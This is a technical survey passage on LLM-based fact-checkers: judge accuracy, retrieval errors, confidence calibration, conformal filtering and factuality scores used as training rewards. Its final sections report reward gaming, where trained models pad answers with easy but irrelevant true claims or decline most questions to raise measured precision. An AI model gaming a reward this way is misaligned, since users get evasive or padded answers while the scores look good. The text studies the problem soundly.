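A senior expert settled the disagreements, and the AI judge was measured against the resulting labels. On about 300 claims not used to develop it, the judge reached a macro F1 of 0.69. For each verdict, F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) and recall (the share of claims deserving that verdict that receive it). Macro F1 is the average of the scores for "true" and "false", weighted equally. About a fifth of the claims were unsupported, so a judge that accepted every claim would score roughly 0.44.

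The reported averages imply that the judge accepted about 73% of the supported claims and rejected about 77% of the unsupported ones. These rates can't apply to ordinary responses, because the judge would then mark at least a quarter of all claims false. It marked fewer than 5% false across the four models that Wilde and colleagues compared. The test claims were presumably much harder to judge than usual.

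Some of the judge's apparent errors may be the experts' mistakes. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one response said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. This review makes the judge look better, but it covered only one kind of disagreement. A similar review of claims that the judge accepted might also have found mistakes that the experts had missed.

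Social media users often ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Both rates are low, however, and they don't measure how often Grok or the fact-checkers were right.

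### Retrieval, judgement and the rules between them

A wrong verdict can come from a search that missed the evidence or from a judge that misread it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the judge evidence selected by human annotators, often called gold evidence, instead of retrieved documents. Across two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four datasets, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, and they conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

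A fact-checker can be less accurate with bad evidence than with none. One of the datasets, ClimateCheck, pairs social-media posts about climate with abstracts of scientific papers, and the two use very different vocabulary. Retrieved abstracts lowered the accuracy of the two Llama models by 24 and 19 points compared with the claim alone. On AVeriTeC, the dataset of real-world claims, retrieved documents raised accuracy by 22 and 7 points. Usmanova and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger commercial model, which again did worse with retrieved evidence than with none.

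The ClimateCheck result partly reflects a weakness in the dataset. A simple statistical model that saw only the words of each claim was right 60% of the time, against 35% for random guessing, so many of the answers can evidently be guessed from the wording of the posts. The result also complicates the conclusion about retrieval. With retrieved abstracts, the Llama models were right on 28% and 35% of the claims. Adding the 14 or 15 points gained from gold evidence would still leave both below the 53% and 54% they scored with no evidence, although the two comparisons used slightly different search methods.

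A fact-checker's accuracy on one kind of claim is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Sanctuary, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking competition, had a macro F1 of 0.70 on claims about biomedical research and 0.31 on ClimateCheck.

Pavlíček and colleagues tracked the evidence through each step of checking 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia-based datasets, FEVER and FEVER 2.0. A small open model served as the judge. In one condition, the checker searched tiny collections that contained only passages the annotators had selected. A single search then gave the judge the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence, but accuracy was still 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC. The checker got 62 of the 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had all the evidence it needed.

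The most common of these errors was answering "not enough information" when the evidence settled the claim. This happened 34 times, and the evidence was complete in 33 of those cases. The judge itself gave this answer in 15 of the 33. For example, given a passage that called a film science fiction, it did not conclude that the film wasn't a horror film. In the other 18, the judge reached a decision, but the system's validation rules replaced it with "not enough information" because the judge's reply didn't seem to justify the decision.

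One of the overruled claims said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim. But the judge then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". The rule had detected a real inconsistency, but the new verdict was also wrong because the evidence refuted the claim.

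Another, more damaging rule required extra checks whenever a claim reported what somebody had said. It identified such claims from a list of verbs, so it treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as reported speech because "states" can be a verb. The validation rules reduced accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%, slightly below the 66% that a program would get by always answering "refuted". These rules are easy to fix, but overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the judge would have seemed too cautious.

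When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the tiny collections with all of Wikipedia and large web archives, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The drop resembles the gain that Usmanova and colleagues found from gold evidence, but missing evidence wasn't always the cause. Almost the whole loss on the Wikipedia claims came from those labelled "not enough information", where the checker was right on 14 of 65, down from 49. It did about as well as before on the claims that had evidence. The full encyclopedia contained pages on the subject of the "not enough information" claims, and the judge now gave a definite verdict. Gold evidence therefore helps both by supplying the right passages and by removing related ones that lead the judge to a definite verdict. Some of the new verdicts may have been reasonable, since nobody checked whether the pages justified them.

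More searching did not recover the loss. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, with an interval for the difference from −5.2 to +2.1.

The exact percentages need some caution, because Pavlíček and colleagues had used the 293 claims while developing the system and tested most of it with one small model. They also gave fixed sets of evidence to ten judges from eight model families. Every judge declined to decide some claims that had a definite label, at rates from 8% to 38%, and larger models were not consistently better. Verdicts also varied between runs more than a test suite's results usually do. When they ran the single-search system twice in the first condition, the judge received identical input both times but changed its verdict on 20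 of the 293 claims.

### Checking against a given document

Some fact-checkers receive a document along with the claim and only have to decide whether the document supports it, for example when checking a summary against the original report. This is easier than checking a claim against the open web, because the checker doesn't have to find the evidence, choose between conflicting sources, judge whether a source is reliable or decide how long to keep looking. A claim that the document doesn't mention is unsupported, whereas a web search that finds no evidence may have missed the right page.

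LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark for this task, with 29,320 test claims from eleven datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that breaks a claim into parts, asks several models from different companies about each part, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree. The paper reports a balanced accuracy of 79.51% on the benchmark (95% interval 78.47 to 80.53), level with the best published system on the leaderboard, which had 79.45%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts (81.9% here) and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects (77.2%).

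Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they ran the test themselves. As precautions, they froze the system beforehand, ran every test claim once and published all the verdicts so that others can recalculate the score. However, the system is secret, so nobody else can repeat the run. It normally also searches the web and weighs sources, but they switched this off for the benchmark, so the result measures only how well it compares a claim with a document. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of its three models working alone scored 79.63%, against 80.00% for the full system, a difference that chance could easily explain.

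Suppose a text makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. At the rates above, the checker would catch 77 of the unsupported claims but also reject 163 supported ones, so about two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. It would report a factual precision of 76% instead of the true 90%. At the same rates, it would report 58% for a text with a true precision of 60%. The better text would still rank first, but the gap between the two would shrink from 30 points to 18.

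The task is easier than checking claims against the world, but results on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions, suggest it is far from solved. GauntletScore and the leading published systems all scored around 60% on it, where guessing gives 50%. Even a correct verdict doesn't establish that a summary is true, because the summary can be faithful to a document that is wrong.

### Texts that mislead with true claims

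A text can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a company cut wages and its workers then went on strike. A report that says "Workers went on strike. The company cut wages." states both facts, but it suggests that the cut was a response to the strike. FActScore gives this report 100%, the same score as a report with the events in the right order, because an average over a list of claims doesn't depend on their order.

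*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests evaluators on MontageLie, a benchmark of deceptive texts made entirely from true statements in a misleading order. The best existing evaluators scored below 65% on AUC-ROC, where guessing gives 50%. AUC-ROC is the probability that an evaluator gives a random faithful text a better score than a random manipulated one. The result held both for methods that split texts into claims and for language models that read the whole text at once, so keeping the text in one piece does not solve the problem.

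The same paper proposes DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as the accuracy of each claim. It beat the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. It suits the strike example, where the source gives a clear sequence, but it doesn't help when a writer misleads by omission. An investment fund that lost money in nine months of the year could describe its three good months accurately and in the right order. Min and colleagues give a milder example, a biography of Mary I of England that says she was excluded from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. The biography's precision is high, and they warn that FActScore may not suit texts with intentional or implicit deception.

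NewsBench has a separate check for one kind of misleading presentation. Experts wrote a flowchart for deciding whether a response to a political question is approximately neutral, with standards that cover one-sided framing. The experts agreed with each other much more on neutrality (an alpha of 0.72) than on factual claims, and the AI judge reached a macro F1 of 0.85. GPT-5.5 did best on facts, with no false claim in 91.1% of its responses, but only 74.8% of its responses passed as neutral, compared with 83.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The neutrality check tests for political slant, so it would not catch the investment fund.

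## What a confidence score means and how it can be used

A fact-checker's verdict is more useful if it comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The system can then act on the verdicts that are probably right and pass the doubtful ones to a person. But people use "confidence" for at least three different numbers.

In the invented text about the Marsh Bridge, a checker might judge the claim that Anna Holt designed the bridge "not supported", with a confidence of 0.9. This verdict confidence is the probability that the verdict is correct, so the claim has only a 0.1 chance of being supported. The model that wrote the text might give the same claim a probability of 0.8, which is a stated confidence. The text's factual precision of 67% under the strictest rule comes only from counting verdicts. It doesn't mean 67% confidence in each claim, since the checker may be certain of every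 verdict.

### Where the probabilities come from

Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A verifier can use these probabilities directly. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, instruct a verifier to answer 1 if a response matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the response is right is then

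p = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If the model gives 0.6 to the token 1, 0.2 to the token 0 and the rest to other tokens, p is 0.75.

Repeated sampling can produce a confidence score even when a model's token probabilities are hidden. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, run a fact-checker 50 times on the same sentence, discard malformed outputs and take the most common verdict. The confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so 40 out of 50 gives 0.8. This method takes a lot of compute, and a checker that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

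The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Developers can also train a component on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct. This may be a separate model that reads the question and the answer, or a probe, which is a simple linear formula applied to the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer.

### Calibration and ranking

A checker is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies:

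P(true | confidence = q) = q, for every q

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts claims into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more claims.

Calibration is different from the ability to separate true claims from false ones. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true. Checker A gives 0.7 to every claim, so it is calibrated but doesn't separate them at all. Checker B gives 0.9 to 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are true, so it is calibrated and partly separates true claims from false ones. Checker C makes the same two groups but gives them 0.99 and 0.01, so it separates the claims as well as B does but is poorly calibrated.

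| Checker | Calibration error | AUC-ROC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| B: 0.9 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.150 | 0.464 |
| C: 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.216 | 1.021 |

The AUC-ROC column measures how well each checker ranks the claims, with ties counting as half. Checker A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a user choose between two claims. Checker C ranks claims as well as B does, and its calibration is easy to repair. With enough labelled examples, a developer can learn to read C's score of 0.99 as 0.9 and its score of 0.01 as 0.4, but relabelling A's scores this way would not improve its ranking.

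In practice, a confidence score can be well calibrated but poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, or the reverse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs, and compared several measures of its confidence. A probe had a calibration error of only 0.10, but its AUC-ROC of 0.55 was barely better than guessing. The average token probability of the answer had the highest AUC-ROC, 0.72, but a calibration error of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it is reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer have probabilities close to 1 by the time it writes them.

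### Scoring rules

The last two columns of the table come from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to each probability once the truth is known. Let a be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let q be the confidence that it is true. The penalties are

Brier: (q − a)²

Logarithmic: −ln q if the claim is true, −ln(1 − q) if it is false

The Brier score penalizes a confidence of 0.9 by 0.01 if the claim is true and by 0.81 if it is false. The logarithmic score penalizes it by 0.11 if true and by 2.30 if false.

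Both rules are proper, which means that the expected penalty is lowest when q equals the actual probability p. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The final term doesn't depend on q, so a confidence q that differs from p adds (q − p)² to the expected penalty. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7 and 0.25 for a confidence of 0.9. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p.

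Some natural penalties lack this property, such as the absolute difference between q and a. When p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A system trained on that penalty would learn to express certainty about every claim that is more likely true than false.

Proper scoring rules also reward useful distinctions between claims, so B scores better than A in the table although both are calibrated. C scores worse than A under both rules because its overconfidence hurts its score more than its better ranking helps. The logarithmic score penalizes C especially heavily, and it gives an infinite penalty to a false claim with a confidence of 1.

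### Turning a probability into a decision

Whether to accept a claim depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let c_FP be the cost of accepting a false claim and c_FN the cost of rejecting a true one. If the claim is true with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Accepting is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

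This rule relies on calibration. Suppose only 75% of the claims that score just over 0.9 are true. If the loss is 9 for accepting a false claim and 1 for rejecting a true one, the average loss from accepting one of these claims is 2.25, three times the 0.75 from rejecting it.

The same calculation shows when a system should abstain. Suppose a person can settle any claim correctly, and sending a claim to that person counts as a loss of 0.5. Accepting has the lowest expected loss only when 9(1 − p) is below 0.5, which means p is above about 0.94. Rejecting has the lowest expected loss only when p is below 0.5. The system should send everything in between to the person.

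### Using the probability as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a verifier can reward the policy with its estimated probability that an answer is correct, instead of a verdict of 0 or 1. Su and colleagues tested these soft rewards on university examination questions in 48 subjects, including law and medicine. The policy had 7 billion parameters and answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training. With REINFORCE, a simple training algorithm, rewards from an exact-match rule raised this to 24.2%. A 72-billion-parameter verifier raised it to 26.6% with yes-or-no rewards and 30.3% with soft ones. Across three algorithms and two verifiers, soft rewards led to higher accuracy than yes-or-no rewards in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points.

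Soft rewards may help partly by reducing noise. If a verifier draws its verdict at random from its own probabilities, a response with p = 0.6 has a 60% chance of getting a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0. The soft reward is 0.6 every time, which removes the randomness without changing the average.

But a soft reward also passes on the verifier's miscalibration. When an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model supplied the soft rewards, the policy scored 10.9% after training with REINFORCE, worse than before training, and 0.3% after training with another algorithm. Su and colleagues explain that small models can assign very low probabilities to correct responses even when their yes-or-no verdicts would be right.

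Under GRPO, however, the same small verifier did as well as the large one (27.1% against 27.0%). This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so rewards of 0.01 and 0.03 have practically the same effect as rewards of 0.1 and 0.3. A verifier that is too cautious by a constant factor then does little harm, as long as it still ranks the answers well.

The verifier compared each response with an expert's answer of about four words. This is much easier than fact-checking, so these results don't show that a soft reward can check facts. The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the test answers, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases, although its grades closely matched those of human graders on a sample of 500.

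*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that uses a finer scale, from 1 to 20. Its score for a solution is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. An ordinary language-model judge outputs only the most probable rating and discards the probabilities of the others. For example, if a judge using a five-point scale assigns one solution a 90% probability of a 5 and a 10% probability of a 4, and assigns another 60% and 40%, the ordinary method gives both a 5. The weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6.

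On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the ordinary judge gave both solutions the same score in 26.7% of pairs, and averaging removed the ties. Kwok and colleagues also judged one pair of solutions 100 times. The ordinary judge tied them 88 times and preferred the correct one 12 times. Averaging put the correct solution first 69 times with five ratings and 77 times with 20. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties with a coin toss would have put the correct solution first about 56 times, so the real gain is smaller than the jump from 12 to 77. With 20 ratings, averaging also preferred the wrong solution 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

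Kwok and colleagues describe the finer scores as better calibrated, but their evidence measures how well the scores separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. They divide the average gap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions by the spread of that gap, and the ratio rises from 0.775 to 0.799. They also convert the scores into a probability that one solution is better than another, using a formula that can't exceed 0.73 even if one solution gets the highest possible score and the other the lowest. These probabilities would therefore be a poor basis for a threshold that depends on how serious each kind of error is, but they can still be used to choose the best of several candidates. Picking among five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, where perfect choices would have reached 92.1%.

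The same scores can help in training, because they can still be higher for better reasoning when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. On mathematics problems, adding the score to the usual reward let the policy reach a given accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. The usual reward still checked the final answers, so this experiment doesn't show that the score could replace that check.

### Training a model to state its confidence

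Ordinary RLVR encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani and colleagues change this by asking the model for a confidence q and subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward:

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the model states its true probability p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to be honest about its chances.

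The logarithmic score would spoil this incentive. A model that reports its true chance of success, p, would have an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0. The model would therefore earn more by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence than by giving an answer with an even chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem, and that any other bounded proper scoring rule does too if correctness has enough weight in the reward.

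On a version of HotpotQA that leaves out some of the necessary paragraphs, the method was almost as accurate as ordinary RLVR (62.1% against 63.0%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the error was 0.21, against 0.46 for ordinary RLVR, which is a large improvement but still a large error. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

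In those experiments, an answer key supplied the value of *a*. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fact-checker instead, so that the method works for long texts. It trains a model to end each sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The fact-checker, a language model with access to evidence, grades the sentence's factuality on the same scale, and a logarithmic reward is highest when the two numbers match.

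Zhang and colleagues compared this method, LoVeC, with LUQ, which generates several answers to a question and measures how far they agree. On a test set about subjects that users had raised with chatbots, one version of LoVeC reduced the calibration error from 21.5% to 2.5%. Its rank correlation with factuality was 0.570, hardly better than LUQ's 0.568. Rescaling LUQ's scores on labelled examples might have achieved some of the improvement in calibration. LoVeC is also about 20 times faster, because it produces the confidence along with the text. Combining a second version of LoVeC with LUQ raised the correlation by about 0.05, so the two methods seem to pick up partly different information.

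The confidence reward is meant to make the model flag errors, so a false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns as much as a true one with a confidence of 10. Other parts of the reward encourage informative answers, and Zhang and colleagues report that neither length nor accuracy suffered. Because the fact-checker grades whole sentences, a confidence of 5 could mean that half of the sentence is wrong or that the model is unsure about all of it.

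A more basic limitation is that the model learns to predict the fact-checker's grade rather than whether the claim is true. If the fact-checker consistently gives low grades to true but obscure claims, the model will learn to give them low confidence. A test that uses a fact-checker with the same weakness would still show excellent calibration.

### Dividing the work between a checker and people

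Jain and colleagues used an AI fact-checker's confidence to decide which sentences people should check. The checker assessed 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models and was right about 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several crowd workers. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the crowd workers were right more often (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to the crowd workers and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

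The gain is small because only 15% of the sentences went to people. It is also slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Sending low-confidence sentences to people helped only because people judged them more accurately than the checker did.

They then tested what the AI should show the people who receive the doubtful sentences. Individual workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quoted passages. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts made them much more accurate when the checker was right (86%, up from 71.3%), but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the checker's overall verdict and confidence also led people to rely on it too much. A confidence score can therefore work well for choosing which cases people should review, but mislead those people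 if they see it.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with the quoted passages and a majority vote. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because these workers took part later and some had done the task before. In a further round, unassisted workers' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the work between the checker and unassisted people gave 90.3% accuracy. By then the passages no longer helped, and showing people the checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate.

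### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

Instead of deciding about each claim separately, a user may want some assurance that a whole answer contains no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, provide this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%. The procedure has five steps:

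1. Collect n example answers, split them into claims and label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a score, using any measure of confidence.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true. If the claims score 0.95 (true), 0.8 (true), 0.6 (false) and 0.5 (true), this threshold is 0.6.
4. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and α = 10%, that is the 90th.
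5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the chosen threshold.

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

To prove this, suppose the new answer and the 99 examples are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown but equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the sorted list. There is therefore a 90% probability that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

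This argument holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor. If false claims often score highly, the chosen threshold rises and the filter deletes more true claims. With reasonable scores, this loss can be acceptable. Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4 answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% on the biographies from FActScore, while keeping most of the claims.

The guarantee is about labels, so it carries over any labelling mistakes. It also holds only on average across questions. If nine tenths of the questions are about famous people and the rest are about obscure ones, a filter could meet a 90% target by succeeding on 94% of the questions about famous people and only 54% of those about obscure people. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this limitation and cites later work that extends the guarantee to subgroups of prompts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference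 for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a version that holds within each group, but notes that a valid filter may keep too few claims to be useful.

The surviving claims may not read well together, so developers often have a language model rewrite them as prose. This rewriting can introduce new fabrications, according to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026). The paper's method avoids the step by adjusting the probabilities with which the model generates whole answers, instead of editing the answers afterwards.

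A more serious problem arises when new answers don't resemble the examples. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied this with models that receive a reference document along with each question. They set the threshold once with examples from the model under test and once with Mohri and Hashimoto's older GPT-4 examples. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. The shortfall was significant on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods avoided the shortfall with one model, but they deleted many more true claims and behaved differently with other models.

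In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply below the target as the proportion rose. Adding false claims to the examples restored the guarantee, but only if the proportion of false claims added was at least about as high as in the new answers. In practice, nobody would know the proportion in the new answers. The threshold also became so strict that the filter deleted every claim in many more answers.

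An empty answer counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no false claims, so Chen and colleagues also report how often the filter leaves any claims and whether those claims are enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter often met the guarantee by returning answers that were empty or of little use. Larger scoring models didn't reliably help. A small model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim did at least as well as the large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

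### Why calibration may not survive training

Training a policy on a checker's scores also changes the answers that the checker sees. Calibration depends on those answers as well as on the checker, as Bayes' rule shows. Among claims with a score of s,

odds that a claim is true = overall odds of truth × P(s | true) / P(s | false)

Training can alter every term on the right. Suppose that before the policy is trained, a checker gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. During training, the policy learns a style of writing that earns 0.9 for false claims too, and the number of false claims with that score rises from 100 to 300. Now only 900 of 1,200, or 75%, are true. The checker hasn't changed, but anyone who still accepts claims at 0.9 is making the harmful mistake described earlier. A later section explains how policies learn to exploit scores.

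Calibration can also fail because the policy improves. If 900 true claims and 100 false ones have a score of 0.9, and the number of false ones falls to 50 while the number of true ones stays the same, about 95% of the claims with that score are true and the checker is underconfident. Choosing the highest-scoring of several existing answers is less of a threat to calibration. If 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 are correct for every kind of question and answer, the same is true of the chosen answers with that score.

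Damani and colleagues measured such a change in stated confidence. On HotpotQA, ordinary RLVR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37. The higher accuracy alone may explain the lower error, because a model that is right 63.0% of the time and always expresses complete certainty would also have an error of 0.37. The trained model's AUC-ROC of 0.50 fits this explanation. On the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

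One remedy is to periodically label a fresh sample of the policy's answers and recalibrate the checker on them. Su and colleagues did something similar when they trained their own 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 responses. They collected the responses while a policy was learning, so the answers varied in quality and format. The larger verifier supplied the labels, which kept the cost down, but its mistakes could pass to the smaller one.

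## Fact-checking scores as a training reward

A fact-checker can score the factual precision of finished texts without affecting them. When developers use that score as a training reward, the model learns to write whatever raises it, and precision can go up without the answers getting better.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have improved greatly at mathematics and code through training on executable checks, but not at getting facts right. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared two of them with ordinary models from the same developers on six sets of questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code does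 too little for factual accuracy, so they looked for a way to reward it.

### Higher precision without better answers

Like FActScore, a reward for precision alone doesn't penalize a model for saying little. In an early stage of training, Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each question, then fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

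Some rewards even encourage models not to answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently re-ran five factuality training methods. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. On 500 difficult questions, the model released with KnowRL declined 93.0%, compared with 10.2% for the model it was trained from. Its measured accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% because the measure leaves out declined questions, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

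Rewarding both the number and the proportion of claims that are supported discourages short answers, but it encourages true claims that don't answer the question. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article whatever the user asks. They saw a milder version in their early experiments. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then stated many correct facts about immigration law.

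### Meta's reward

The reward that Chen and colleagues propose has a term for each of three qualities: precision, detail and relevance.

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · J

T is the number of claims that the checker extracts from the answer, and F is the number it finds supported. J is 1 if a judge rates the answer better than a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original, untrained model, which also writes the reference answer. λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1.

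The table compares three invented answers, with illustrative values of λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.5. It assumes the judge prefers only the full, relevant answer over the reference.

| Answer | Supported claims | Plain precision | First two terms | Whole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Full and relevant | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| Accurate but irrelevant | 40 of 40 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

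Precision alone ranks the single fact above the full answer. The first two terms together reverse that order, but they rank the irrelevant answer highest. The full answer ranks first only when the relevance term is added.

This order depends on the weights. The irrelevant answer leads by 0.20 before the judge's verdict, so μ has to be larger than that to overcome the lead. The main model in the study used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it had no separate term for detail. With those weights, the irrelevant answer would still score slightly higher, 0.976 to 0.957. A win with the judge then adds as much reward as about ten points of precision, which is enough to decide between two similar answers but not always enough to keep a digression from scoring higher.

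Chen and colleagues trained a model with each of several combinations. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer better than the original model's. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
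| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question, and such statements are easy to get right. Anyone who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this model over the main one.

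Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers in this experiment, possibly because of the 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With it, an answer containing a single true claim scores only 0.50, while an answer with ten true claims out of ten scores 0.91, so the precision term already rewards some detail.

### Results and their independence from the checker

Training lowered the main model's hallucination rate (the share of claims without support) from 55.0% to 31.9%, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. Nearly half of the drop, 10.9 of 23.1 percentage points, came from the fine-tuning that preceded reinforcement learning.

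Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of existing answers to favor the better one. They paired answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. Precision reached 67.8%, almost as high as with the full method, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

The win rate averaged 54.4% but varied across benchmarks. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, precision rose by 32.6 points, more than on any other benchmark, but the win rate was only 47.1%.

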